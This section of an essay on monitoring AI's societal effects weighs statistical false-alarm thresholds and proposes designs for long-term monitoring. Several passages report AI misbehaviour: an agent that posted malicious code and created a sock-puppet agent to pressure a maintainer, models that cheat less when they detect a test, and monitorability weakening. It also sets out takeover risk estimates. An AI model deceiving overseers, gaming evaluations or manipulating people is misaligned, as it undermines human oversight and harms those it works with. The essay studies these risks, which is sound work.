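An undirected search of the payroll data would have raised dozens of false alarms, and a permanent monitoring programme would face new ones every month. Suppose a public institute follows 1,000 monthly series, on subjects from hospital admissions to exam results, and investigates any reading unusual enough to occur by chance only 1% of the time. Even if AI has changed nothing, an average of 10 series (1,000 × 0.01) will cross that threshold each month. If each takes an analyst a week to check, the institute will need two or three full-time staff just to dismiss false alarms.

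A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more real changes. At one in 100,000, the institute would get a false alarm only about once in eight years. But if AI suddenly moved one series by three times its usual monthly variation, the chance of catching the change in the first month would fall from 66 per cent with the looser threshold to 8 per cent with the stricter one. If the change persisted and the noise in each month was independent, the institute could average the data over about four months to get a 90 per cent chance of detection, compared with two months under the looser threshold.

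For slow trends, stricter thresholds cost years. The table applies Weatherhead and colleagues' formula to the main example, with a larger number in place of 3.3 as the threshold tightens:

| Chance of a false alarm in each series | False alarms per check of 1,000 series | Number in place of 3.3 | Years to detect the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 3.3 | 6.9 |
| 1% | 10 | 3.9 | 7.6 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 4.6 | 8.5 |
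| 0.001% | 0.01 | 5.7 | 9.9 |

Three extra years is a fairly modest delay in exchange for cutting false alarms from 50 to almost none. The delay matters more when a harm is growing fast or is hard to reverse. It barely affects the detection of very large effects, such as the rise of "delves", which became 28 times as common as expected and would have passed any sensible threshold.

The calculation also assumes that the analysts understand the noise. In many social series, seasonal patterns, strikes and changes of definition make unusual readings more common than the formula predicts. A recession would set off dozens of alarms at once, in response to real changes that were not necessarily due to AI.

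Too many alarms can make people stop responding. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program seemed accurate in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. A monitoring institute with a tired staff could also miss real harms and raise too many false alarms.

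### Harm that arrives all at once

The delay before monitoring detects a harm matters most when the harm is sudden and permanent. An AI takeover would be an extreme example. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped develop the practice of training AI models on people's ratings and had just joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of a takeover within three years. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he meant a situation in which AI systems "call the shots" and people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military.

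If development continues as fast as possible, Christiano thinks the chance is "something like a coin flip". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, gives his estimate for the coming year alone. These numbers are an expert's judgement, since there are no past takeovers from which to calculate a rate. But the objection would still be serious if the true risk were a tenth as large. A record that needs seven years to reveal a trend is too slow to warn people of something that may happen in three. With the same noise, a trend would have to be about 9 per cent a year for anyone to expect to detect it within one year. After a takeover, people could no longer act on what they had detected.

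An AI system might also tamper with the evidence. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports an incident that Christiano described, from a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). An agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the project's maintainer got in the way, the agent created a second agent that posed as a user and argued that the change was reasonable. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes Christiano's broader fear that AI could make it unclear who was responsible for a crisis.

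Data on AI can be faked, a problem atmospheric scientists never had. Factory staff in Hebei hid their materials from inspectors, but they couldn't hide the CFC-11 that had already escaped into the air. Of the sources of data on AI, online posts are probably the easiest to fake in large numbers. Payroll records would be harder to fake, because real employees would notice if their wages didn't arrive.

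A sudden harm may still have gradual precursors. Christiano found the trajectory of the previous three to six months extremely alarming, and said it was roughly what he would expect shortly before something very bad. If someone used the same method each month to count how often AI agents deceive their supervisors or break out of their limits, other people could check that impression. But people already know to look for this danger, so the count would be closer to a repeated targeted test than to untargeted monitoring. It also wouldn't help if the first serious attempt succeeded.

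In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in the same week as the lectures, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect a different course. They think AI will transform society and its abilities will keep improving quickly, but people and organisations will adapt more slowly, and this will determine how fast society changes. They want a broad range of defences, of which alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) is only one. They think resilience is the most neglected of these defences and should become central.

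Kapoor and colleagues' new research organisation plans to measure specific harms and benefits, and to look for early signs that AI is automating AI research. In its first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers produced by leading AI agents. The group intends to repeat the tests regularly with better models, which is wise because the results could be out of date within months.

The disagreement depends on whether a very capable AI could get around the institutions that slow down other technologies. One bottleneck Kapoor and colleagues discuss is clinical trials, which take years and delay people who want to use AI to develop medicines. This is good evidence about the pace of ordinary adoption, but weaker evidence about a system that doesn't intend to ask for permission, so the case for resilience doesn't fully answer Christiano.

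Resilience gives monitoring a more realistic purpose, to find where society is becoming fragile before something breaks. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes a way to assess how vulnerable and resilient a country is to advanced AI, on the grounds that tests of models before release have limited power to predict risk. AISI plans to map where people use AI, including uses that developers didn't anticipate. If hospitals came to depend on one company's model, for example, such a map could reveal the dependence before the model failed.

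Christiano's warning is a good reason to put preventing takeover ahead of long-term monitoring when the two compete for the same money or people, but a weaker reason to postpone monitoring altogether. If the next three years pass without a disaster, researchers in the 2030s will want to know what was normal in 2026, and by then it will be too late to measure it.

### Models that recognise tests

Even for sudden harms, targeted tests are becoming harder to interpret because AI models increasingly recognise them. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

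One small experiment suggests how much this can matter. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task that offered a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of attempts without it and 53 per cent with it. peralice did the work in a couple of days, tested only one artificial task, and calls the work very tentative.

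Safety tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests with how they handled similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. The results moved in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was incorrect. A model may therefore do worse in a test because it has guessed the purpose wrongly.

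Either way, the remedy is to compare tests with ordinary use, which OpenAI has begun to do. But ordinary use is an imperfect check. Companies often monitor AI agents by having another model read their actions and written reasoning, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the institute expected, according to the technical report behind that warning, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

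Records of outcomes, such as the number of trainees a law firm hires, avoid part of this difficulty. Tests and monitors may give misleading results if a model behaves well only when it detects signs of being watched, but hiring numbers don't depend on whether it detects those signs.

### Four design choices

Nobody has monitored AI's effects for long enough to learn which design works best. The following suggestions are inferences from the atmospheric cases and the calculations in this section, and they might be wrong.

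One approach is to keep a small set of series fixed for many years, even after the worry behind them has faded. If there were 20 of these and each had a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm in a given month, they would raise about one false alarm every four years, few enough for people to take every alarm seriously. Analysts could search hundreds of other series with looser thresholds and treat the results as leads to check against new data.

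Second, someone should store samples of real conversations with the users' consent, preferably outside the company that produced them. The archive could be small. At the rate Sharma's team found for severely distorted beliefs, 0.076 per cent, a random sample of 10,000 conversations a month would contain about 90 cases a year. That is enough to notice a doubling of the rate, even if nobody thought to look for it until 2035. A harm that occurred in one conversation in 100,000 would appear only about once a year, so the archive would not replace reports from users. Asking for consent would also make the sample less representative, and the archive would need strong protection.

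Third, two organisations should measure the most important quantities independently, as NOAA and AGAGE do to catch each other's errors. Two AI institutes that asked the same model to classify the same company's chats would have little more protection than one, because the model would make the same mistakes for both. They would do better to use different models and, where possible, different sources of data. Duplication would catch measurement errors, but not coincidences in the world, which would appear in both records.

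Finally, monitoring needs a separate way to identify causes, planned before a problem is detected. Scientists could not have traced the new CFC-11 to eastern China from NOAA's global average alone. An AI company could release an update in randomly chosen regions a month before the rest, so that the other regions serve as a comparison group for that month. Statistics offices could ask employers about their use of AI on the same form that asks how many people they employ.

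It would also help to measure things that should change only if AI is responsible, as measurements of carbon tetrachloride helped with CFC-11. Suppose the number of junior translators falls. If AI is doing their work, the amount of translated text should hold steady or grow, but if customers have run out of money, it should fall too. Checking this would require someone to have been measuring the amount of translated text since before the number of translators fell.
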